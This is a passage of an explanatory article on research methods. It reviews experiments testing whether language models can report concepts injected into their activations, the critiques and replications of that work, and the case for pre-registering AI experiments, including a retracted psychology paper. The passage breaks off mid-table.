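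Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of what happens inside a model that was not a toy, and that he did not expect anyone to. He added that the poor scores were part of the reason Redwood stopped working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that the method had been useful on many small models, and that an explanation of how one of them does modular arithmetic had held up well. The two views are compatible, because an explanation can pass a strict test in a small network even if no comparable explanation exists for a large one.

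The same caution applies to introspection experiments on smaller models, and to training methods that work in a small experiment but not in a production model. In each case, someone has to repeat the test on the larger model. For addition, that would mean giving it 395 + 204, patching in the supposed carry, and checking whether the answer changes from 599 to 609.

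## Whether models can report thoughts planted in them

Research on introspection, a model's ability to report its own internal states, started with a large model, whereas research on arithmetic usually starts with a small model and then tests whether a large one works the same way. The first striking success came from Claude, whose activations only Anthropic can change. Other researchers have had to test whether models can introspect using other models, often with different measures, and their results range from complete failure to a strong signal.

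### How concept injection works

A model's remarks about its own thoughts are hard to check, because nobody knows what it was "thinking" when it made them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by planting the thought. The method, concept injection, is a form of steering with four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a direction for bread.
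2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activity and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the bread direction at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. Repeat the question without adding anything, to count false alarms.

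Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the model describes its state correctly.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model. A model that works out what it is thinking about by reading its own earlier words does not qualify.
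- Metacognitive representation: the model represents a fact about its state, such as "a thought about love", before it puts that fact into words. An urge to say "love" is not enough.

A grader who sees only the reply cannot check all of this, so Lindsey scored replies by four simpler rules. The model has to report detecting a thought, name the right concept, report the detection before mentioning the concept, and stay coherent. A reply that meets all four rules counts as a strict success. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation.

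### What Claude reported

| Model | Strict successes at the best layer and strength | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Other released Claude models | Lower | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions of Claude trained to refuse less | Mixed | Frequent in some versions |
| Base models, before any training as an assistant | No more than the false alarms | Fairly frequent |

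The 20% comes from 50 randomly chosen words, injected about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey found that layer by trying many, and the best of many settings tends to look better than it is. It is somewhat reassuring that Opus 4.1 still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials when a reworded prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. With that prompt, the model didn't need to claim a detection to mention the injected word.

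Other changes to the experiment had larger effects. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. Injecting random directions produced successes in 9 of 100 trials, and only at a much greater strength.

### The failure on Llama-3.1-405B

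The obvious next claim is that any large model with similar training can report planted thoughts. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of this claim on Meta's largest open Llama model. The experimenter chose Llama as the closest open match for Claude Opus and expected it to succeed sometimes, but less often than Claude.

The test used Lindsey's prompt and a matching depth, layer 84 of 126. It covered two concepts ("love" and text in all capitals), five strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials of each combination. There were no strict successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without injection. Weak injections left the text coherent, but the concept did not appear. Strong ones produced the concept as nonsense such as "caps caps caps". A finer search of the strengths in between and further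 trials at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing.

If a setting's true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 20 trials is (1 − p)^20. At Claude's best rate of 20%, that chance is about 1%, so a setting that worked as well would almost certainly have produced at least one success. At a true rate of 5%, the chance is 36%, so 20 trials in one setting provide little evidence about a weak ability. Pooling trials helps if the same strength was right for both concepts and both prompts. In that case, 80 trials used the right strength, and the chance of no successes at a 5% rate falls to about 2%.

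Extra trials cannot make up for testing only two concepts, however, because detection rates can vary widely between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, reported an injection in 97% of trials for "trees" and in none for "monuments". If Claude's 20% came from one concept in five working every time and the other four never working, two concepts drawn at random would have a 64% chance of both failing, however many trials were run. Neither "love" nor all capitals is among the 50 words behind Lindsey's 20%, although all capitals was one of Lindsey's hand-picked examples.

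The experimenter listed several other reasons for doubt:

- The test ran on a compressed copy of Llama's weights, because the full version was too expensive to run. Compression could disturb the directions in the activations.
- Anthropic probably used different code for the injection, and a small difference could matter.
- Llama might form a signal internally without reporting it, and the experimenter did not look for one.

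### What earlier tests had found in the same model

The choice of layer may matter more than any of these. In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, had already tested Llama-3.1-405B with 821 words at eight layers from 20 to 90. At layer 30, the model reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent replies and named the concept in 12.9%. Detection was lowest at layer 70 (4.3%) and correct naming at layer 80 (0.7%). There were no false alarms in 50 trials. The LessWrong test used the region two thirds of the way through the model, a sensible choice because it had worked in Claude, but this was where Lederman and Mahowald had found the lowest rates in Llama. Their best layer was only about a quarter of the way through.

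Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled replies, counted closely related words as correct, and averaged over four strengths that they had kept partly because detection at the best layer reached 25%, so their figures do not show that Llama passes the strict test. The null result therefore covers two concepts in the second half of Llama, and whether the model can pass the strict test elsewhere remains open.

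The LessWrong experimenter concluded instead that introspection as Lindsey measures it depends on Anthropic's particular training, at the scale of the largest Claude models. The post calls this conclusion "weakly held". It is a new, narrower claim made after a failure, but it is not a post hoc rescue, because the experimenter gave up the broad claim instead of finding a success to support it. However, the experiment did not test Anthropic's training. Claude and Llama differ in many other ways, and only Anthropic can compare versions of Claude trained differently.

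### A softer measure in a smaller model

The post also suggests that Llama may detect the injection but fail to report it. It cites work on smaller models that was done before the Llama result, and so cannot have been an attempt to salvage it. In February 2026, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues set out in *Latent Introspection* to extend Lindsey's finding to a model anyone could study, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

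The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model could still draw on what it had stored about the earlier text, but the concept was no longer being added to its activations as it answered. The researchers supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", rather than collecting and grading replies.

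With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Grading sampled replies would have missed this. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without injection and 39.9% with it.

This test is much less demanding than Lindsey's, because a model can pass without naming the concept or writing a coherent reply of its own. The result also depends on the prompt in ways that no one predicted. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested every combination of four descriptions of the experiment and six choices of background document, and published all 24 results. The best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "salient", combined with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped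 Qwen a lot lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Someone who had seen Llama-405B fail could then easily cite the 39.9% as evidence that large models can introspect after all, even though the model, prompt, measure and injection timing had all changed. The LessWrong experimenter avoided this by stating that the two measures are not directly comparable.

### Whether injection just makes a model say "yes"

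A strong injection into a model's activations may simply make the model less sure of its answers. A model that would normally say "no" then sometimes says "yes", which is correct whenever there was an injection. Victor Godet, a physicist, raised this objection in late 2025 in *Introspection or confusion?*, after testing Mistral-Small, a model with 22 billion parameters. As the injection grew stronger, the model became more likely to answer "yes" to "Do you detect an injected thought?", but also, by a similar amount, to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

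Lindsey had checked for a bias toward "yes" by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Godet replies that counting answers can hide the bias. Comparing log-odds, the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), is better because the same shift in log-odds can change the probability by a lot or very little. For example, adding 3 to the log-odds raises the probability of "yes" from 5% to about 51% when the model is fairly unsure, but only from 0.005% to about 0.1% when it is nearly certain of "no".

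The same problem affects one of the controls in the Qwen study, where the document and injection together raised the chance of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, multiplying its odds by about 82. If a control question such as whether humans can breathe underwater started with a 0.001% chance of "yes", multiplying its odds by 82 would raise that chance to only about 0.08%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that such questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is compatible both with no bias and with a bias big enough to explain the whole effect. Questions on which the model was already unsure, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several of the 24 conditions they shifted more than the question about injection. Replacing the concept with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so if bias explains the result, concept directions in particular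 must cause that bias.

*Introspection or entropy?* compares log-odds in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted the log-odds for the question about injected thoughts no more than for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" (a difference of 0.013, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16). But the models differed greatly, from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. A report that covered only the small Qwen model and a small Llama model (+3.27) would have looked like a clear success, so it matters that the post shows all 14. A member of Pearson-Vogel's team pointed out in the comments that these tests left the injection on while the models answered, which adds noise that the team's own design avoids.

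Lederman and Mahowald have stronger evidence against a general bias toward "yes". They measured the odds of "yes" at intermediate layers in Llama-405B and Qwen3-235B. Injection mostly lowered these odds or left them about the same for ordinary questions whose answer is "no". It raised them for the question about injected thoughts, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model ultimately answered "no".

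The researchers also tested for a bias specific to this kind of prompt by asking absurd questions that likewise said half the trials were controls. In 29% of replies at one of the best settings, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were well above zero but lower than the rate at which it reported its own injections. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its reports about itself are weak evidence at those layers.

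Lederman and Mahowald found that the model reported injections in itself much more often than in another model, and at first they took the gap as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt about another model was also much longer. When they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, it reported fewer injections there too. They withdrew their interpretation and explained why in an appendix. Some of the gap remained when both prompts were short, but they were no longer confident about what it meant.

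### Asking where instead of whether

In a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, Godet described a test he ran after his negative result. He injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one, so a bias towards answering "yes" could not raise its accuracy. Small models could identify the sentence, and accuracy increased with model size. Godet had changed the measure after a failure, as someone attempting a rescue would, but he did so to remove a bias he had already demonstrated, and he wrote that he had been sceptical and had not expected the new test to work.

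Two later studies also used tests that a bias toward "yes" cannot affect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) switched to such tests after finding the bias again in small models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten words and asked the model which one. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters beat the 10% expected from guessing, on words held out from the earlier stages of the study. Accuracy was low when the concept's name replaced the chosen word and nothing was injected, so the models were not just picking the word that fitted the concept.

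These results support the claim that a model can locate a word with unusual activations, which is weaker than Lindsey's claim. Such a word might attract the model's attention directly, and the model could then give its position without representing anything about its own state.

### Causal bypassing

That possibility is an example of causal bypassing, which Morris and Plunkett named in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (November 2025). It occurs when an intervention changes an internal state and also produces a correct report of that state by a path that does not go through the state. A good test therefore needs an intervention that could plausibly produce a correct report only through the state.

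Naming the injected concept does badly by this standard. The direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is, so a model that has already said "I detect a thought about" will tend to finish the sentence correctly. Saying whether there was an injection does better, because the direction for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of injection. But Morris and Plunkett later added a note that even this part of Lindsey's test might not avoid the problem. The "yes" bias is one way it could fail.

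If the injection is still active when a model answers, it can make the model say the concept's name directly, which is the easiest way for the model to name the concept without detecting it. Lederman and Mahowald ruled this out in Qwen3-235B by removing the injection before the model answered. The model reported injections about as often as before, but when the injection had been in the middle or later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less. Much of its apparent success at naming had therefore come from the injection still being active. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", regardless of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the model can detect that something is odd without knowing what, and then makes up the content.

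Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content in the smaller Qwen. They removed the injection, asked the model to choose the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine, and read the answer from a late layer. With the best of the 24 prompts, the answers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept, though the model never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as such, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

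Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested another explanation, that models detect something unusual without recognizing that their activations were changed. Lindsey's experiment could not separate these possibilities because the unusual trials were exactly the ones with changed activations. Singh and colleagues added prompts telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept, which made the input strange without tampering with the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choice was between an injection and nothing, but they also frequently labelled the obsession prompts as injections. When given a third option for manipulation through the text, they still could not tell injections from obsession prompts.

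Singh and colleagues accept that introspection does not require knowing where a thought came from, and they do not conclude that these models lack introspection. Their result is evidence against the more specific claim that the models' reports track changes to their activations. Lindsey found that Claude could report an injected word while correctly copying an unrelated sentence, so it does not simply mistake injections for text. But nobody outside Anthropic can run the obsession test on Claude with real injections for comparison.

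### Features that carry the signal and features that block the report

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. At the best layer and injection strength, Gemma reported an injection in about 39% of trials, with no false alarms. The researchers used a tool that breaks each MLP's activity into features, and found two kinds that matter.

Gate features push the model towards its default answer of "no". They are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Returning the 200 strongest gates to their no-injection level, while leaving the injection in place, cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model falsely report injections in up to 25% of trials. The features that most strongly promote "yes" had no such effect, which is hard to reconcile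 with a simple bias towards "yes".

Evidence carriers are features in earlier layers that respond to the injection and suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of them each contribute a little. Some respond to one subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others are more general. Returning them all to their no-injection level roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, but no small group of them was necessary.

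The researchers also made the reports more frequent by altering Gemma. Removing the direction that the model uses to refuse requests raised detection at a lower strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training one extra vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. These results support the idea that the ordinary model has a signal it seldom reports, but they only show what the altered model can do.

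Macar and colleagues' results also bear on the claim that Anthropic's training is special. In OLMo, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the early versions could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones. The ability appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. The released version reported an injection about 10 percentage points more often on injected trials than on ordinary ones. When Macar and colleagues repeated the preference training, the ability appeared with the original preferences but not when they shuffled which reply was preferred. So a weak form of the ability can come from a common method and open data. The LessWrong post mistakenly says this team's results came from Anthropic's models, which makes them seem to support its explanation more than they do.

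Knowing which circuit produces the reports is not enough to tell whether they count as introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the change, but the program would not represent its own state in any interesting sense. The gates and evidence carriers could be a more elaborate version of such a rule.

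### Which claims hold up, and how to test the rest

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reports and names an injected concept | Supported at about 20%, though only Anthropic can repeat the test |
| Some open models report injections more often than a general "yes" bias would produce | Supported in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama-405B, at some layers and with some prompts |
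| Large models with ordinary training achieve strict successes at Claude's rate | Not supported; Llama failed with two concepts at later layers |
| Only Anthropic's training produces the ability | Doubtful in general, untested for rates as high as Claude's |
| The reports come from the model representing its own state | Not shown in any model |

One further experiment on Llama-405B could settle most of the disagreement about that model. A researcher would use the full weights and Lindsey's 50 words to choose one layer and one injection strength, including early layers in the search. The researcher would then fix everything, including Lindsey's four scoring rules, before running one trial on each of 100 new words and 100 trials without injection. Passing could require at least 11 strict successes and no more than 2 false alarms. If the new words resemble the old ones, a model with a true success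 rate of 20% would reach 11 successes 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would do so only 1% of the time. A model with a rate near 10% could reach 11 or fall short, so a narrow failure would not rule out a weaker ability.

A pass would refute the claim that only Anthropic's training leads to strict successes. A failure would rule out a success rate like Claude's at that setting, but would not show that Anthropic's training causes Claude's successes. To show that, Anthropic would have to run the same test on copies of Claude from before and after each stage of training.

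Anthropic could also use a test from *Introspection or entropy?* to find out whether Claude detects a particular concept or only a disturbance. The researcher injects "masquerades" and asks the model whether it detects a thought about oceans. The open models said "yes" about as often as when the injected concept was oceans. The LessWrong experimenter called this the decisive experiment to run on Claude. If Claude said "yes" much more often when the injected concept matched the question, with the injection removed before it answered, its reports would depend on the content of the planted thought. Adding the obsession prompts from Singh and colleagues would then show whether Claude can also tell a planted thought from one prompted by the text.

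## Registering predictions before the test

The proposed test of Llama-405B would prove little if the researcher set the passing score at 11 only after counting 12 successes. Pre-registration lets readers check that the passing score came first, because the researcher files the plan before running the test. Medical researchers have registered trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website, since 2000, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s. Pre-registration is still uncommon in AI research.

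### A registration for the steering claim

After steering at layer 20 lowered false answers by only 1 point, the researcher in the running example suspected that M settles its answer by layer 15, so that adding d at layer 10 should work. A registration for this new claim might look like this:

| Item | What the researcher writes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Adding d (attached as a file) at layer 10, at strength 4 and at every token of the reply, lowers false answers on T from about 30% to about 20% | Reporting layer 12 because it worked better |
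| Model | The exact weights of M, identified by a checksum (a short code computed from the file), run without compression | Switching to M′ or to a newer M |
| Prompts | The full instructions, and 1,000 questions from T that nobody on the team has run | Rewording the instructions until the effect appears |
| Measure | False answers as a share of all 1,000, graded by a named version of a grading model; "I'm not sure" counts as not false, with a separate tally | Choosing the kinder of two graders |
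| Exclusions | None; a garbled reply gets one retry and then counts as false | Dropping awkward questions |
| Pass rule | A drop of at least 7 points, with "I'm not sure" rising by no more than 2 | Calling a 3-point drop a success |
| After a failure | Report it, and stop using the layer-15 explanation to defend d | Moving on to layer 5 without mentioning layer 10 |

The 7-point threshold is based on how noisy the measurement is. If the noise with and without steering is independent, the measured drop will typically be off by about 2 points. Leaving aside the limit on unsure answers, a true drop of 10 points would then pass 94% of the time, a true drop of 5 points 16%, and a true drop of 1 point, like the one at layer 20, less than 0.2%. A researcher who thinks a 5-point drop would be worth having can set a lower threshold and use more questions, but has to do so before running the test.

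The last row needs a positive control, because without one the researcher can always blame a failed test on the setup. The registration could require that adding d at layer 10, at high strength, first change at least half of M's answers to 50 easy questions such as "Is Paris in France?". If it doesn't, the main test is void, and the researcher may repair the fault and run it once more, publishing both attempts. If the control passes and the main test fails, the claim has failed. The researcher can still try layer 5 or a second direction, but must label those runs exploratory in the write-up.

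The registration should also mention the failure at layer 20 and any trial runs at layer 10. Otherwise, readers will think the second attempt was the first.

### Who holds the time stamp

Most AI researchers already keep a dated history of their code in a system such as Git, but this is much weaker evidence than a registration. The dates come from the researcher's own computer, which can be set to any date, and the researcher can rewrite the history. A researcher can also keep several plans in a private history and later show only one.

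Researchers can have a third party record the date of their plan by submitting it to a registry. The two registries that psychologists use most are OSF, run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, and AsPredicted, run by a group at the University of Pennsylvania. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains that both sites produce a time-stamped document when a researcher submits a plan. The researcher can publish the document at once or keep it private until the study is ready, so a registry doesn't automatically expose abandoned plans.

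The time stamp on a registration doesn't show that the results came later. In a drug trial, patients enroll over months and their visits leave dated hospital records. In AI research, someone with a model on a local machine can run 1,000 questions in the morning and register the "prediction" after lunch. AsPredicted asks researchers whether they have already collected data, but it can't verify their answers.

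Economists' experience suggests that a registry also needs people to use it properly. Collins (2024), in *The preregistration halo*, cites a review of the American Economic Association's registry that found researchers never register over 90% of randomised trials in the field. Of the trials they do register, they register only half before the intervention begins, and most of the entries lack detail. Collins's own count showed that researchers had marked only about half of the trials due to end between 2014 and 2019 as completed.

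### Registered reports

Registration does not address journals' preference for positive results, and a researcher whose registered test fails can still leave the result unpublished. A researcher who expects editors to reject a failed test also has a reason to write the plan vaguely, so that several outcomes would count as success.

In a registered report, according to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy*, reviewers assess the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. When the results come in, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data, but they can't reject the paper for failing to find the expected effect. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* was the first to accept registered reports, in 2013.

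Early review also catches design faults while researchers can still fix them. In the study of Gemma's wagers, a reviewer could have asked for the missing control, a direction computed from high and low wagers. Asking for it after the null result is less useful, because by then the researchers know which result would save the claim.

### What changes when researchers register

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Among those published later, when investigators had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 (8%) did.

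Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Before registration, an investigator could have reported such a result as the main finding, and switching in 12 of 25 trials would be about enough to account for the fall. But nobody knows how often the earlier investigators did that, and other things changed over the same decades. Ordinary heart treatment improved, for example, which left less room for a new drug to help.

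Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found a similar gap in psychology. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the 71 registered reports and 96% of the 152 ordinary papers they examined. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original result, but the rate was still 50% among the 30 that tested something new.

Ordinary registration seems to do much less. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, presented by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues at the Peer Review Congress in 2025, compared 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples (an average of 960 people versus 537), but the researchers found no association between registration and statistical significance or effect size. They concluded that registration "did not appear to prevent P hacking", meaning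 the search for an analysis that gives a significant result. But the estimate for significance is imprecise. If the coefficient is on the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the 99% interval for registered studies' odds of a significant result runs from roughly half those of unregistered studies to nearly double.

The two psychology results are compatible if much of the filtering of null results happens at journals. Every study in the 193 pairs had been published, so the comparison would miss any registered null result that journals rejected. With a registered report, that result would be published.

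None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register. Van den Akker's team warned in an earlier paper, quoted on the PLOS blog *Absolutely Maybe*, that researchers who choose to register may differ from others in many ways. Careful researchers may register more often, and researchers may save the registered format for hypotheses they already distrust. There is fairly good evidence that registered reports contain more null results, but it is unknown how much of the difference registration itself causes.

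Van den Akker and colleagues checked 300 papers against their registrations and found inconsistencies in the measures, data collection, statistical model and criteria for drawing conclusions. Authors often failed to disclose these inconsistencies. Supporters of registration usually reply that researchers may change their plans if they report and justify the changes.

Rubin objects that permission to depart from the registered analysis removes the main benefit of registering it. A 5% false-positive rate is a property of the whole procedure for choosing and running an analysis. If that procedure is "run the registered analysis, unless the data suggest a better one", nobody can calculate its error rate, because nobody knows which other data would have prompted a change. A registered study that allows such changes therefore has the same problem that Gelman and Loken described.

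Rubin is right about the revised analysis, but the registered analysis keeps its error rate if the researcher also reports it. If the steering researcher discovers after the run that the grader marked some correct answers as false, the paper can report the drop under both the registered and the corrected grading, and readers can decide how much weight to give the correction. *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration*, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, names three aims in its title. Preregistration still serves the last two when a deviation is disclosed, even where it no longer reduces bias.

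Rubin also cites a survey of 351 conference poster presenters. Those who had registered their studies were no more or less likely to say afterwards that they had expected their results (r = −.01). Registration may therefore not protect researchers from hindsight bias, but it does give other people a document to compare with what the researchers remember.

### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In 2023, John Protzko and sixteen colleagues published what looked like direct evidence that good research practices work. The team included two of the best-known advocates of reform in psychology, Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using large samples, registration, confirmatory tests and open methods. The expected significant effect appeared in 86% of replication attempts, compared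 with an average of about 50% in earlier projects. The team credited the methods for this and stated that they had registered all the analyses, including those for the project as a whole.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, showed that the project was designed and registered to test a "decline effect", the idea that studying a phenomenon can make it shrink. One author proposed the idea, and confirming it would have challenged physics as well as psychology. The data did not support the hypothesis. The published paper never stated it, moved most of the registered analyses to the supplement, and focused on replicability instead.

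Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec*, found two analysis plans in the project's OSF files. The first, from 2018, was for an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix. The second, from 2019, was for exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. Neither plan described the main analysis of replicability. The team uploaded the code for the main analysis about a year after the second plan.

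The missing plan mattered because replicability can be measured in many ways. Hullman lists three choices that departed from earlier definitions. The paper counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the expected direction, whether or not it agreed with the first confirmatory study. It included laboratories' replications of their own findings. It also pooled repeated attempts at one effect with attempts at different effects. Each choice is defensible, but the replication rate depends on them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large project published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates of 55% by claim and 49% by paper from the same replications.

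Even a perfect registration would not have justified the causal claim, because all 16 findings got the rigorous treatment and there was no comparison group. Bak-Coleman and Devezer made this point in an earlier version of their critique, which *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes. The 16 effects might have been easier to replicate than those in other projects.

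*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reprints the editors' reasons. The editors found that the paper misstated what the project was designed to test and reported data and analyses incompletely. They also found that the authors had not registered the measures and analyses supporting the claim in the title, and had chosen some of these "with knowledge of the data".

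All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the false statement about registration, but they disputed the editors' other concerns. Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes them as saying, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors". In the comments under Hullman (2024), *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, one critic denied that the case was an embarrassing mistake and said the paper had obscured the study's original purpose. Hullman, who had reviewed the case for the journal, agreed with the retraction. She could not find registrations for most of the pilot studies either, although the paper claimed that they existed. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whose blog published her posts, replied that many papers have similar faults and are never retracted.

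Both sides accept that the central analysis was unregistered and that the paper said otherwise. They disagree about whether the authors hid a change of question. The authors have a partial defence, because an effect that doesn't shrink when people study it again will usually replicate, so the failure to find a decline is related to the high replication rate. But that relationship doesn't determine how to count replications or what rate to call high, and a plan would have had to specify both.

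The case is closer to Kerr's hypothesising after the results are known than to a post hoc rescue, because the authors didn't use the 86% to defend the decline effect. Registration partly succeeded, since critics could read the 2018 plan and show that the question had changed, but the journal's reviewers could also have read it before publication.

### Registering experiments on AI models

Vaccaro quotes three economists, Horton, Filippas and Manning, who doubted that registration could help "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". They reason that a plan has some value when an experiment is expensive, as ordinary ones are, but that anyone who distrusts the result of a cheap experiment can run it again.

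Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. Psychologists have to pay and schedule human participants, which limits how many versions of an experiment they can try, but AI researchers have no similar limit. She ran 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index, which usually falls between 0.3 and 0.6 in people, ranged from below zero to above 1 across her versions. Rerunning one published version would reproduce its result but wouldn't show the results of the other 2,429. Publishing the code wouldn't show them either, since it normally contains only the version the researcher kept.

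Her proposed template asks for the items in the steering registration above, with some additions for AI:

- The exact model version, the date of access and the sampling settings, because a developer can change a model without changing its name.
- The instructions and version of any model that grades the answers.
- Every model and prompt in a planned robustness check, with a promise to report all of them.
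- Rules for adjusting the design after a pilot. If accuracy is under 20%, for example, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context, and if it is over 90%, the researcher switches to harder questions from a reserve set.
- A history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis.

The rule about robustness checks makes a lucky result much less likely. If each model has a 50% chance of showing an effect by luck, three models named in advance will all show it 12.5% of the time. If a researcher instead tries six models and reports only three that worked, the chance of finding at least three is 66%.

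The pilot history answers the objection that anyone can explore first and register the winner. If a researcher tries fifteen prompts on M and registers the best, a "confirmatory" run with the same questions and no randomness will repeat the pilot. A reader who knows about the fifteen prompts will ask whether the questions were new. A dishonest researcher can leave the other prompts out, but Vaccaro replies that making a false statement on a public record is riskier than not mentioning something nobody asked about. She hasn't tested whether researchers who use the template reach different results.

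Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers who train a predictive model register twice, once before training and again before the final test. The first registration fixes what counts as success, a choice that can completely change the conclusion. In earlier work on how widely social media posts spread, a model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was nearly 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts did. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. When the team watched machine-learning researchers try their registration template on an exercise, they found that several would probably have overestimated their models' performance without it.

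Registration allows unplanned work as long as researchers label it. This addresses another complaint, that registration discourages discovery because interesting behaviour in AI models often turns up when nobody is looking for it. Hase and colleagues found the weak link between tracing and Fact Forcing by trying tasks they had thought of after a failure, and registering their first test wouldn't have stopped them. Registered predictions that fail can also be discoveries, as some were in a study of sign errors in mathematics. Registration does take hours of planning, and researchers must occasionally report an analysis that now looks second-best. Because AI experiments are relatively quick and inexpensive, researchers can register and run a test of a surprising result within days.

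### Waiting for the next model

A registration doesn't by itself prove that the researcher wrote it before looking at the data. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to prove this. The researcher develops the whole procedure on existing models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterward. Because the model's release date is public, readers don't have to trust anyone's account of when the data arrived.

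The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might list model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and specify what happens if a developer launches a new family. It also needs to set how many unusable replies a model can give before the researcher moves on to the next one. Without that limit, the researcher could find a technical reason to skip a model whose results contradicted the prediction.

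Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations, varying the prompt, sampling settings and number of items per prompt. They counted a configuration as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews "AI" or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

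| | Reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks across 20 models | 23 | 44 |
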